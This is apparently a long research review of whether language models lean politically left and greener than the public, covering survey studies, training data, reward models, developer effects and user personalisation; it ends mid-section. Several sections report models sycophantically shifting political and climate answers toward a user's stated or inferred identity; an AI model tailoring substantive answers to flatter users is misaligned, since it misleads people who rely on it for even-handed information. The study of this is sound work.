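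Forced-choice questionnaires also differ from how people normally use language models. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the written answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Republicans saw a left slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats in models from seven, so the result does not depend on conservatives alone. However, these judgments compare the answers with the readers' idea of a neutral answer, not with what a population thinks about issues such as the death penalty or school vouchers.

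In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. They are all consistent with 30 answers per model, so one answer would change a model's percentage by about three points.

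| Model | Only left | Only right | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini the most balanced of the six. Gemini usually gave both sides of a question, while Grok usually gave one side, with its left-leaning and right-leaning answers roughly cancelling out. Grok is more likely than Claude to give a one-sided answer to any single question.

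The test has no human benchmark for most questions. One exception is the death penalty, which GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against, although The Decoder notes that a majority of Americans have supported it for decades. The Decoder also objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with the scientific consensus, in which case an answer with only left-leaning arguments may be accurate.

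### Topics on which models do not lean left

*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) makes the most careful comparison of topics. The researchers collected 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries and gave them to six models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 families. To count as reliable, an answer had to stay the same when they paraphrased the statement or swapped the order of the options, and reverse when they negated the statement. It also had to be clearly the most common answer across 30 random draws. These tests filter out answers that reflect only a tendency to agree with any statement. That tendency could make a model look closer to left-wing and centrist parties, which agree with more of the statements than right-wing parties do.

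In their reliable answers, all the models agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones, though the smallest had few reliable answers on most topics. The medium-sized and large models strongly favoured a larger welfare state and a liberal society. Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 clearly favoured environmental protection, and the larger Llama models moderately favoured it. But GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama models also favoured law and order, a right-wing cause, and there was moderate support for a liberal economy and restraint in public spending. The models took no clear position on migration, one of the most divisive issues in Europe.

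Ceron and colleagues conclude that the models have political biases but no consistent worldview. Santurkar and colleagues found something similar in the United States, where models that were liberal overall gave conservative answers about religion. So the view is wrong if "general" means that a model leans left on everything, at least for models of 2022 and 2023. Models do lean left fairly reliably on green issues, welfare and social liberalism.

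Some of the exceptions may have since disappeared. In the *Post*'s test, GPT-5.5 argued against the death penalty and for higher taxes on the wealthy. But the two tests differ too much to show that models have changed, since models judged European policies in one and answered American questions in the other.

### Whether the greenest models are the furthest left

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, provide some evidence that green and other progressive answers vary together. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without asking for an opinion. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer of the description probably thought of the person. The figures had labels for the causes they support or oppose, such as environmentalism, equality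 or nationalisation, so the researchers could calculate a model's average rating for each cause.

A single axis from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation in these ratings. Prompts in English, French and Spanish produced relatively warm descriptions of both environmentalists and people who champion human rights, equality and minorities. Among American models, Gemini described figures associated with inclusion more warmly than Grok did, and the same was true of figures associated with sustainability. The method itself produces some of this overlap, because many environmentalists also support the other causes, so a warm description of one person raises the average for several labels at once.

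Comparing the German environmental survey with the political tests suggests that green answers are not just part of a general left lean. In the survey, the Grok models were among the least green and the Gemini models gave some of the greenest advice. Yet Americans have rated Grok's answers as strongly left-leaning and Gemini's as roughly neutral. If greenness only reflected a general left lean, Grok's answers should have been greener than Gemini's.

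Differences in model versions and tasks may explain the mismatch. When a user asks about a disputed policy, Gemini may give both sides, but when it has to rate its agreement with a number, it may still agree that people should fly less. Even so, the mismatch is a good reason not to infer a model's environmental answers from its overall political score, or its political score from its environmental answers. A proper test would ask many current models both political and environmental questions and compare their answers with those of the same human population.

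### Pretraining text

The most obvious possible cause is the text that models learn from. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and Reddit posts of the same three kinds. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test again.

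The models generally shifted toward the political lean of the text they were trained on. In the largest shift, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social axis that runs from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). Most other shifts were small. On average, Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. The experiment shows that training text can cause a political lean, but the researchers deliberately chose partisan text, whereas ordinary training data are a mixture.

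The 2025 study *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* classified documents in openly published training sets and found about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the Pile, a widely used pretraining collection, 4.46 percent of documents leaned left and 1.75 percent leaned right.

The imbalance was greater in the data for later training. In one set of sample answers, 2.27 percent of documents leaned left and 0.36 percent leaned right, a ratio of about six to one. Political documents are rarer at this stage, but each may influence the model more because developers use this data to teach it how to answer. Document counts can't show whether that happens. Still, the imbalance makes a left lean unsurprising, even if the developer didn't intend one.

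### Instruction tuning

Faulborn and colleagues compared base models in the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families with the assistants that developers make from them. They used 30 versions of the prompt and classified 88,110 freely written replies. The base models scored around zero, and the assistants in all three families scored further left, which suggests that pretraining text is not the whole explanation for the lean.

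The base models' scores are hard to interpret. A model gets a left score when it agrees with left-wing statements and disagrees with right-wing ones, so a score of zero can mean that it is balanced, agrees with everything or answers at random. Base models also do not answer questions reliably. One Llama 2 base model looked moderately left-wing with one introduction to the statements and strongly right-wing with another, and Ceron and colleagues got no reliable answers from any base model. Instruction tuning may therefore have given the models their left lean, or it may have made them coherent enough for an existing lean to appear.

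*The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that tuning gives a shallow alignment and leaves the model's internal partisan structure intact. This suggests that the political associations come from pretraining, even if the tuned model's answers sound neutral. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) examined seven model families and instead emphasized the role of later training. The base models were often much more neutral between countries, and in six of the seven families, later training moved the answers toward the developer's own country or region. The result held when the researchers reworded the questions, used fictional identities or let the models write freely.

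The findings are compatible if pretraining teaches a model what different political camps say and later training determines which camp its default answers resemble. That would also explain how Feng and colleagues could shift a model's political leaning with text alone. But the second study is about loyalty to countries, and a preference for higher carbon taxes may not arise in the same way.

### Reward models

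Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, looked more closely at reward models, which score answers during later training. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. A reward model without a lean should, on average, score the two sides equally.

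The study started with three openly available reward models that their developers had trained on human preferences. All three gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The gap was widest in the largest model, but the models also differed in their training data.

Human raters might have preferred left-wing answers, so Fulay and colleagues next trained reward models without human preference data. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a base model with published pretraining data, to score true statements above false ones on each of four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, school science, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts written by other models. Of the 12 reward models, 11 still favoured the left-leaning statements.

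The researchers then looked for an explanation in the truthfulness data. They had removed the political content, which made up about 2 percent of one set and less than 1 percent of the others, but the lean still appeared. They also tested whether style could explain it, since a reward model could confuse false statements with right-wing ones if both contain more words like "not". They trained a simple model that uses only runs of three words. It showed a similar lean on the facts written by other models, but had no clear relationship to the results on the other three sets. Style may explain part of the lean, but probably not most of it.

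Finally, they estimated the gap for each of 15 topics. The table shows how much higher the left-leaning statement scored on average, which is the sum of their regression's baseline and its adjustment for the topic. A minus sign means the right-leaning statement scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained only on truthfulness |
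|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Average of all 15 topics | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The reward models trained on human preferences favoured the left on all 15 topics except taxation. The gap was widest on climate change, at about twice the average, and almost as wide on the related topic of animal rights. A general left lean cannot explain the extra gap on climate, so something about the topic itself must contribute.

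By contrast, the reward models trained only on truthfulness showed a small gap between left-leaning and right-leaning statements on climate, and the adjustment for the topic was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap was much wider on unions, although school science does not cover them. On five of the 15 topics, including taxation and the death penalty, the right-leaning statement scored higher.

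This pattern gives little support to the idea that truthfulness training makes models greener because climate science is true. The results also make it harder to attribute the whole lean to the politics of human raters. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open. One possibility is that the base model already associates certain political positions with reliable-sounding text, which would fit Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models inherit values from their base models. Another is that the test itself contributed to the result, since GPT-3.5 leans left and may have written more convincing statements for that side.

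### Size, country and developer

Studies disagree about whether larger models lean further left. Exler et al. and Fulay et al. found that they do. Faulborn et al. found that size had little effect among tuned open models, and Kunkel et al. found no effect of size on environmental attitudes.

Differences in reliability may explain much of the disagreement. In Ceron and colleagues' tests, the largest Llama 2 model gave statistically clear answers to more than 80 percent of the statements, while some smaller models did so for only about 40 percent. Unreliable answers partly cancel out, which moves a small model's score toward the centre. Kunkel and colleagues, who saw no effect of size, had removed the unreliable models first. This explanation is untested, but it fits the results better than the idea that adding parameters makes a model more left-wing. Faulborn and colleagues also compared a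 narrower range of sizes, with no tuned open model above 40 billion parameters.

Exler and colleagues saw no effect of a model's country of origin, since the Chinese DeepSeek R1 and the American S1 had similar scores. This is weak evidence because both 32-billion-parameter models are fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Kunkel and colleagues also found no pattern by country on the environment.

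A model's origin matters a good deal on questions about world politics. Buyl and colleagues found that Chinese models answering in Chinese described Chinese, Russian and North Korean leaders more favorably, while American models answering in English were more favorable to Hong Kong's opposition and Chinese human rights activists. The language of the prompt had a similar effect to the origin of the model. Origin could matter more here than on environmental questions because governments and developers have stronger reasons to care how a chatbot describes a head of state than how it rates a statement about recycling.

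Comparing companies within one country is the best way to test whether models reflect their creators, and Grok is the most informative case. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, which he has promoted as an alternative to "woke" AI. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, Grok 1.5 was at the conservative end of the American models and Gemini at the progressive end. But Harrison reports that when Americans judged written answers in 2025, they rated xAI's models as having the second-strongest left slant. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Grok ranked as the most left-slanted of the major models in a second round late that summer.

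Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had shifted noticeably as politics in Washington changed. By June 2026, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the *Post*'s test, though it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. Its answer on transgender rights contained only right-leaning arguments, in line with Musk's public position, which The Decoder takes as a sign that someone at xAI intervened on particular topics. The article also suggests that Grok leans left elsewhere because xAI trained it on much the same text as its competitors, or even on their outputs.

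Arya, the chatbot of the right-wing social network Gab, is even harder to reconcile with the idea that models reflect their creators. Gab advertises its Christian values and conservative principles, yet half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Google's models appear to have moved from the progressive end in Buyl and colleagues' study to the most even-handed in the *Post*'s, although the two tests measure different things. Developers can evidently change a model's answers on topics they work on, but its default answers can still differ from what they want.

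### What secret training data leave open

In 2023, Hartmann and colleagues suggested three sources for ChatGPT's lean: the web text it was trained on, the people who wrote and ranked sample answers, and the filters against harmful content. Researchers still can't say how much each contributed, because OpenAI has not published the material. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes for the same reason.

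The gap matters most for the most widely used models. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that closed models scored markedly higher on cultural progressivism than models with downloadable weights. Closed models tend to differ from open ones in size, pretraining text, human raters and hidden instructions all at once, and an outsider who can only send prompts cannot separate these influences.

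The experiments that do isolate a cause used RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia, which are small or old models that differ greatly from current chatbots. A result for one stage of their training may not carry over to a system that goes through many more. Researchers could instead use a fully published model such as Olmo 3. They could tune separate copies of its base model on preference data from raters with different politics, then ask every copy the same environmental and political questions. If the green and left-wing answers rose and fell together, the raters would be a common cause of both, but if only the left-wing answers changed, the green ones would need a separate explanation.

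## The view that models answer the person who seems to be asking

Survey researchers have studied for decades how people adjust their answers to the interviewer, and some researchers argue that language models do something similar. On this view, a questionnaire measures how a model responds to the asker it infers from the prompt, so part of the model's left lean may be an adjustment to the academic who seems to be running the test. A user who comes across differently would then get different answers to the same questions.

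This view holds that models shift their answers when the asker states a political identity, and there is good evidence for this. It also holds that the lean in their default answers comes from a guess about who is asking, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Changing only the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, ran the most direct test. In April 2026 they put 1,643 questions to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass Test, a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and the Pew panel behind OpinionQA. For the 1,540 panel questions with separate answers from Democrats and Republicans, they counted a model as closer to the party whose answers had the smaller Wasserstein distance from its own.

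The first round had no introduction and produced 9,858 responses. For the second round, the researchers kept both quizzes and the 500 panel questions that divide the parties most, and asked each question in six ways. One version had no introduction. Another began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and a matching version named a progressive Democrat. The other three introduced the asker as a university researcher auditing AI, someone who worked at a progressive think tank, and someone who worked at a conservative one. The question and answer options were the same in all six versions. This round added 21,132 responses, for a total of 30,990.

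When the asker gave no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. Their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 57 to 63 percent of the 1,540 panel questions and on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 most partisan ones. When the asker was introduced as a conservative Republican, the share on those 500 questions fell to between 14 and 43 percent, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models crossed from the left half of the scale to the right. GPT-4o stayed on the left, but its score moved from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to 2.

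The share changed less when the asker was a progressive Democrat, rising to between 85 and 93 percent. On Törnberg and Schimmel's distance measure, the models' answers moved 0.081 closer to Republicans' answers for the conservative asker and 0.010 closer to Democrats' answers for the progressive one, so the rightward shift was about eight times as large.

Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models to describe the asker. When a prompt gave no identity, 94 percent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. In another test, on the 30 most partisan questions, each model had to name the option the asker wanted to hear before giving its own answer. The models named the Democratic option 75 percent of the time by default, 87 percent for the progressive Democrat and 19 percent for the conservative Republican.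 Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that ordinary bias tests partly measure how models adjust their answers to an asker who seems, by default, to want left-wing ones.

### How much of the default lean this explains

The eightfold difference seems to support that conclusion, because telling a model that the asker is progressive changes little if the model has already assumed it. But a ceiling effect could produce the same result. Each model gave one letter per question, and a single answer can't fully match those of a divided group. So a model that already picks the typical Democratic answer can't get much closer to Democrats, whatever its reason for picking it.

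The ratio is also unstable because the leftward shift is so close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the main test and averaged four runs, the progressive asker moved the models no closer to Democrats. The contrast is smaller when measured by counting questions. The progressive asker raised the Democratic share by 10 to 17 points and the conservative asker lowered it by 28 to 62 points, a ratio of roughly three between the midpoints.

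The asymmetry was smaller in a test that gave models more room to move left. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models write short commentaries on invented news items. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13, scored each commentary from −10 (left) to 10 (right). When the prompt described the user as belonging to a right-leaning group, the most responsive models moved up to 9 points to the right, compared with up to 7 points left for left-leaning groups. Much of the eightfold difference therefore probably comes from the multiple-choice test.

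Törnberg and Schimmel accept that there may be a ceiling effect, but they want to rule out another explanation, that training has made models resist conservative cues. They note that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. With only six models, this correlation just misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. It could also arise because models that started further left had to move further to end up in about the same place.

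The models clearly followed conservative cues, so resistance to those cues is a weak alternative explanation. A stronger one is that a model has its own left-leaning default and also adapts to whatever identity a user states. Such a model would have little room to move left and plenty to move right, so it would produce the same asymmetry and correlation.

The models' reports about the asker can't settle the matter either. Törnberg and Schimmel note that a model's stated reasons may not match the computation behind its answer. When asked what the asker wants to hear, a model may name the option it would have chosen anyway. The models also rated the default asker's politics at 3.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). This is almost exactly the midpoint, which fits poorly with an asker who supposedly wants the Democratic answer three times out of four.

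The best evidence comes from a small follow-up in the same paper, in which the asker was either an ordinary American, a student or a retiree. If the default lean came mostly from models adjusting to an academic asker, much of it should disappear when a retiree asks. The table shows how far the answers were from Democrats' answers on the 30 most partisan questions.

| Stated asker | Average of six models | GPT-5 |
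|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Student doing civics homework | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| None | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Retiree with a mailed survey | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary American | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Conservative Republican | 0.72 | 0.82 |

When the asker was an ordinary American, the models' answers moved on average only about 7 percent of the way from their defaults to the answers they gave the conservative Republican. GPT-5 accounts for most of that movement. Its answers moved about 22 percent of the way, so a guess about the asker may explain part of its default lean. The other five models show little sign of this. A defender of the view could reply that the models infer a progressive retiree too, but Törnberg and Schimmel did not ask the models what these askers wanted to hear.

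The researchers themselves call the default lean real and say they have not established that it would disappear under a neutral prompt. They also found that the Political Compass Test has 36 right-wing propositions and 20 left-wing ones, so a model that tended to agree with everything would score on the right, but all six models scored on the left.

In the main prompts, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could also work as an instruction to write like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel think this almost certainly explains some of the shift. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same pattern appeared, with smaller shifts, in the think-tank versions, where the asker only mentions working for the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress.

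Törnberg and Schimmel's results support the conclusion that a model's default score, which describes how it answers an anonymous person with a questionnaire, is a poor guide to what it will tell someone who has declared their politics. They recommend that researchers vary the asker and report both the default score and how much it changes. Their results do not establish the stronger conclusion that the lean mainly reflects who seems to be running the test.

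### Signals other than a party label

A user's vocabulary can also signal a political side. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed models.

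The researchers also changed the premise of a question, for example by mentioning either pressure on public services or economic growth before asking about immigration. The average gap was 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for loaded terms. The premise result is harder to interpret, because in the multiple-choice version a model that agreed with both premises would seem to have changed sides. Both results could occur without the model inferring anything about the user. A loaded term may make one side's arguments more probable because the two often appear together in training text.

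In a third test, the prompts included biographies that combined a user's ideology, race, gender, age and education in 2,700 ways. Calling the user liberal or conservative moved the models' answers in that direction. Stated ideology affected the answers far more than the other four traits did, even though those traits also partly predict how people vote.

Fu and colleagues tested the effect of a user's identity separately from that of the user's opinion and found that models differ in which one influences them more. Kimi-K2.5 was among the models that shifted their answers most in response to a group label, but it shifted slightly away from opinions that users argued for. Llama 3.3 responded little to labels but responded to opinions more than any other model. Across the 13 models, the response to labels and the response to opinions had a correlation of −0.76. A test that varies only the asker's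 party, as Törnberg and Schimmel's did, could therefore miss models that are mainly susceptible to arguments.

The clearest sign of stereotyping came when the user's label conflicted with the opinion they expressed. If the prompt described the user as a "Committed Conservative" but the user argued for the left-wing side, commentaries by Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right, so the label outweighed the user's argument. However, the prompt told the models that they were writing for a user with this background, which encourages some tailoring. The scores are also imprecise, since human ratings of 100 responses correlated only moderately (0.63) with those of the judging models.

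### Climate and the environment

Törnberg and Schimmel report results for all topics together, so their figures do not show how far answers about the environment moved. Other studies suggest that these answers can also shift with the user. In the German benchmark, a user's stated occupation changed the environmental scores of three models. Energy was one of the five policy areas in Fu and colleagues' test. One of their news items reported that stricter air-quality standards had led to 22 percent more investment in renewable projects and 12 percent higher compliance costs for manufacturers, and a commentary could stress either figure.

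Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, would infer a user's politics from opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They created a right-leaning and a left-leaning user, each with four opinions that did not name a party or mention the environment. They entered the opinions either as custom instructions, which ChatGPT applies to every conversation, or by chatting until ChatGPT saved them to its memory. They then asked ChatGPT eight questions in new conversations and compared the answers with those from an account with no stored opinions.

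One question asked for the three biggest problems in the world. Climate change came first for the account without opinions and for both versions of the left-leaning user. For the right-leaning user, environmental degradation came third when the opinions were in memory. When they were in custom instructions, the list was conflict, economic inequality and disruptive technology, with no environmental problem.

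When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT advised the left-leaning user with custom instructions to press governments and businesses to meet their sustainability goals. Its answer to the right-leaning user supported clean technology but warned against "unnecessary government interference". The inferred politics changed the priority ChatGPT gave climate change and the remedies it proposed, but all the accounts got much the same answer when the researchers asked how climate change affects the world.

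The study is small, and the researchers asked most questions only once per version. When they repeated the question about recent news on another day, the same account mostly got different stories, so any single difference between the lists could be due to chance. But the differences point in the expected direction across several questions, so chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

Chatbots' answers about climate may change when a user appears to distrust science. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) describes a test in which the campaign group Global Witness asked chatbots whom to trust on climate, using a conventional persona and a conspiratorial one. The group found that the answers varied greatly with the information the chatbots had about the user. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, Grok recommended climate scientists and journalists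 to the conventional user. Its list for the conspiratorial user included people whom the fact-checking organisation Desmog classes as climate misinformers. The conspiratorial persona was extreme, so the result suggests a risk for a particular kind of user rather than what most people see.

*When AI sees hotter*, a 2026 study by Tamang and Zheng, changed the role of the model rather than the identity of the asker, although Kunkel and colleagues cite it as evidence that claims about climate impacts can depend on "who asks". According to *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts* (Tamang, 2025), the researchers took statements from the 2023 synthesis report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The report attaches a confidence level to each statement. GPT models rated their own confidence in these statements, once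 directly and once in the role of a climate scientist.

The models' answers were generally more confident than the panel's, and the gap widened when the models were prompted to play a climate scientist. Tamang describes this as overestimating the impacts of climate change, but the models overstated the certainty of the findings, which is different from predicting larger impacts. At least one model did not overestimate, and Tamang's doctoral thesis, *Climate in the Machine*, uses it as a baseline. The study is useful evidence about persona prompts, but whether a real climate scientist asking the question would get a more confident answer remains untested.

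### Ordinary personalisation

Most people do not state their party when they ask a chatbot a question, but the chatbot can still pick up information about them from earlier conversations. Princeton researchers measured the effect of this information just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results for 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races.

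The participants installed a browser extension that sent election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. ChatGPT answered each one twice with memory on and twice with memory off, because its answers vary even under the same settings. Two AI models from different companies then rated the answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to 3 (favours Republicans), with no indication of which answers had been generated with memory on.

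Memory moved the answers toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers equate 0.12 standard deviations with roughly a tenth of a point, so the average shift was slightly smaller than that, at 1 to 2 percent of the scale's length. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The other partisan differences seemed to be in what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone.

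By comparison, the conservative Republican in Törnberg and Schimmel's test moved GPT-5's score on the Political Compass Test by 1.54 points, more than a third of that scale. The two scales measure different things, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

A declared party probably shifts answers more than memory does because it is a stronger signal. It identifies the user's side directly, while a history of questions about recipes, work and travel may reveal little or suggest the wrong party. As a hypothetical example, suppose that declaring a party moves an answer by one point, and that memory suggests a party for one user in five and is right for three quarters of them. The wrong guesses cancel some of the right ones, so the average shift toward the user's own party is only 0.1 points across all users. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that age, race, gender and education have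 much less effect than stated ideology, which is consistent with this explanation.

A small average shift can also hide large effects on a few people. In one example from the Algorithms+Elections Project, a Michigan Democrat asked for voting advice and named protecting democracy as their main concern. The answer without memory scored 0, while the one that drew on memory scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Chance may account for some of the difference between these two answers. The full distribution of shifts would show better than the average whether some users regularly get strongly slanted answers.

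What the information contains seems to matter more than whether it is in memory or in the prompt. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found no consistent difference between opinions in memory and the same opinions in custom instructions. But ChatGPT saved nothing when they repeated the opinions up to ten times, and it stored the right-leaning user's opposition to diversity programmes only when directly told to remember it. Ordinary users may therefore have few explicit political opinions in memory, although ChatGPT's memory has changed since that study.

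The tasks differ as well. Törnberg and Schimmel asked for the model's view on the most divisive questions they could find and required a single letter. In that format, a small change in probabilities can switch the answer to the other side. The Princeton questions were mostly requests for information about candidates and events. The facts limit how far those answers can move, and the emphasis of a long reply can change without the reply switching sides. No study has compared a declared party with ordinary memory using the same questions and the same version of ChatGPT, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

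The Princeton figure also leaves out some ways users reveal their politics. Even with memory off, a chatbot often has access to a user's full name and approximate location, so the comparison answers may already have been slightly personalised. The researchers also wrote the questions, so every participant used the same neutral wording. In real use, people choose their own wording, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that this choice sometimes reverses a model's answer.

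This suggests that default answers to environmental questions are a reasonable first guess at what someone will read if they ask in plain terms and have never told the chatbot their politics. The guess is much less reliable for users who say they are conservative or whose stored opinions make that obvious.

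## The view that the gap is knowledge and not bias

A model's default answers may be greener than the public's because the model is better informed. The climate scientist Hausfather argues in *Consensus machines* (2025) that pretraining makes common, consistent answers more probable, that later training favours replies people rate as good and safe, and that web search adds current evidence. As a result, Hausfather writes, models usually give the mainstream answer on climate change, vaccines or evolution, and users have to try hard to get a different one. Kunkel and colleagues also say that the green attitudes they measured seem largely to represent the scientific consensus.

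On this view, the evidence supports a particular response to some survey statements, and the public knows only part of that evidence. A model that reports the scientific literature will therefore differ from the public, and this is no more a bias than a doctor's disagreement with patients about antibiotics. Each step is at least partly true, but how much of the gap the argument explains depends heavily on which statements the pollsters chose.

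### Which statements have a factual answer

The table sorts the 17 statements in the German survey by what would settle a disagreement about them.

| Kind | Statements, in short | What would settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Climate change threatens the foundations of life in Germany; environmental protection is often a pretext for raising prices | Evidence |
| Evaluative | We need more growth even if it harms the environment; we should accept a lower standard of living; we should use no more resources than regenerate; we must find ways to live well without growth; everyone is responsible for the environment we leave behind; other things than nature matter for a good life | A decision about which goals matter more |
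| Emotional | Worry about future generations; outrage at deforestation and ocean plastic; joy when people try sustainable lifestyles; annoyance at environmentalists who dictate how to live; anger at missed climate targets | The respondent's own feelings |
| Mixed | Much about the consequences of climate change is exaggerated; environmental protection means better health and quality of life for all; the industrial world has reached the limits to growth; only a fundamental change in the economy and way of life can solve environmental problems | Evidence and a judgement together |

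The argument works well for the statement about the foundations of life in Germany. Scientists can measure heat, drought and floods and estimate the damage, so there is good evidence for a model's agreement with the statement, whatever share of the public disagrees. The statement about prices is also factual, but it concerns the motives of companies and governments, which climate science does not study. The climate literature therefore can't justify a model's disagreement with it.

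Evidence is relevant to the evaluative statements but cannot settle them. Two people can accept the same forecasts of income and environmental damage and still disagree about growth, because one gives more weight to jobs and the other to forests. Someone who learns that the damage will be worse than expected may reasonably change their mind, but they still have to judge how many jobs a forest is worth. A model's strong disagreement with the statement on growth therefore goes beyond the science.

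The argument doesn't seem to apply to emotions. Information can show that anger is misplaced, for example if Germany has met the target. But a model can't be better informed than a person about a feeling it may not have. If its answer means that anger would be appropriate, the model has made a value judgement.

The survey's labels are misleading here. The two statements that climate science bears on most, about the foundations of life and about exaggeration, are both in the affect index. The cognition index has six evaluative statements, three mixed ones and the one about prices. Kunkel and colleagues at one point describe cognition as capturing factual knowledge, but the index does not test such knowledge.

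Knowledge could therefore explain more of the gap on affect than on cognition. Suppose the public averages 6.5 on the two climate statements, the same as its overall affect score. A model that took the strongest green position on both, and otherwise answered like the public, would score 3.5 points higher on two of the seven statements, which would raise its index by one point. That is nearly as large as the difference between German women and men. On cognition, a model can hardly score far above the public without taking a side on growth, sacrifice or responsibility.

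### What scientists and the public believe

The claim that the public lacks knowledge found in the scientific literature is easiest to defend on the cause of global warming. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) checked a random sample of 3,000 climate papers published since 2012, found four sceptical of human-caused warming, and put the consensus in the literature above 99 percent. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities in 2024 and 2025, about 60 percent of American adults said that warming is mostly caused by humans. Only about one in five knew that more than 90 percent of climate scientists agree on this.

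A share of papers and a share of people are different quantities, and many of the papers take no explicit position on the cause of warming. But the difference between the two shares is far too large to come from the method of counting. A model that attributes warming to human activity is correct, even though it disagrees with a good part of the American public.

None of the 17 German statements is about what causes global warming. The consensus on the cause also doesn't extend to what governments should do about it, so the 99 percent figure can't support a model's answer on growth or living standards.

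People's mistakes don't all make them less green, either. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, studied 1,201 people who were already concerned about the climate, because even such people often misjudge which actions cut emissions most. Someone who overestimates the effect of recycling and underestimates the effect of flying less could score high on the German survey and still be badly informed. The argument can explain a green skew only if the public's errors mostly make people less green. That is plausible for the threat to Germany but unproven for the survey as a whole.

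### Whether models report the literature

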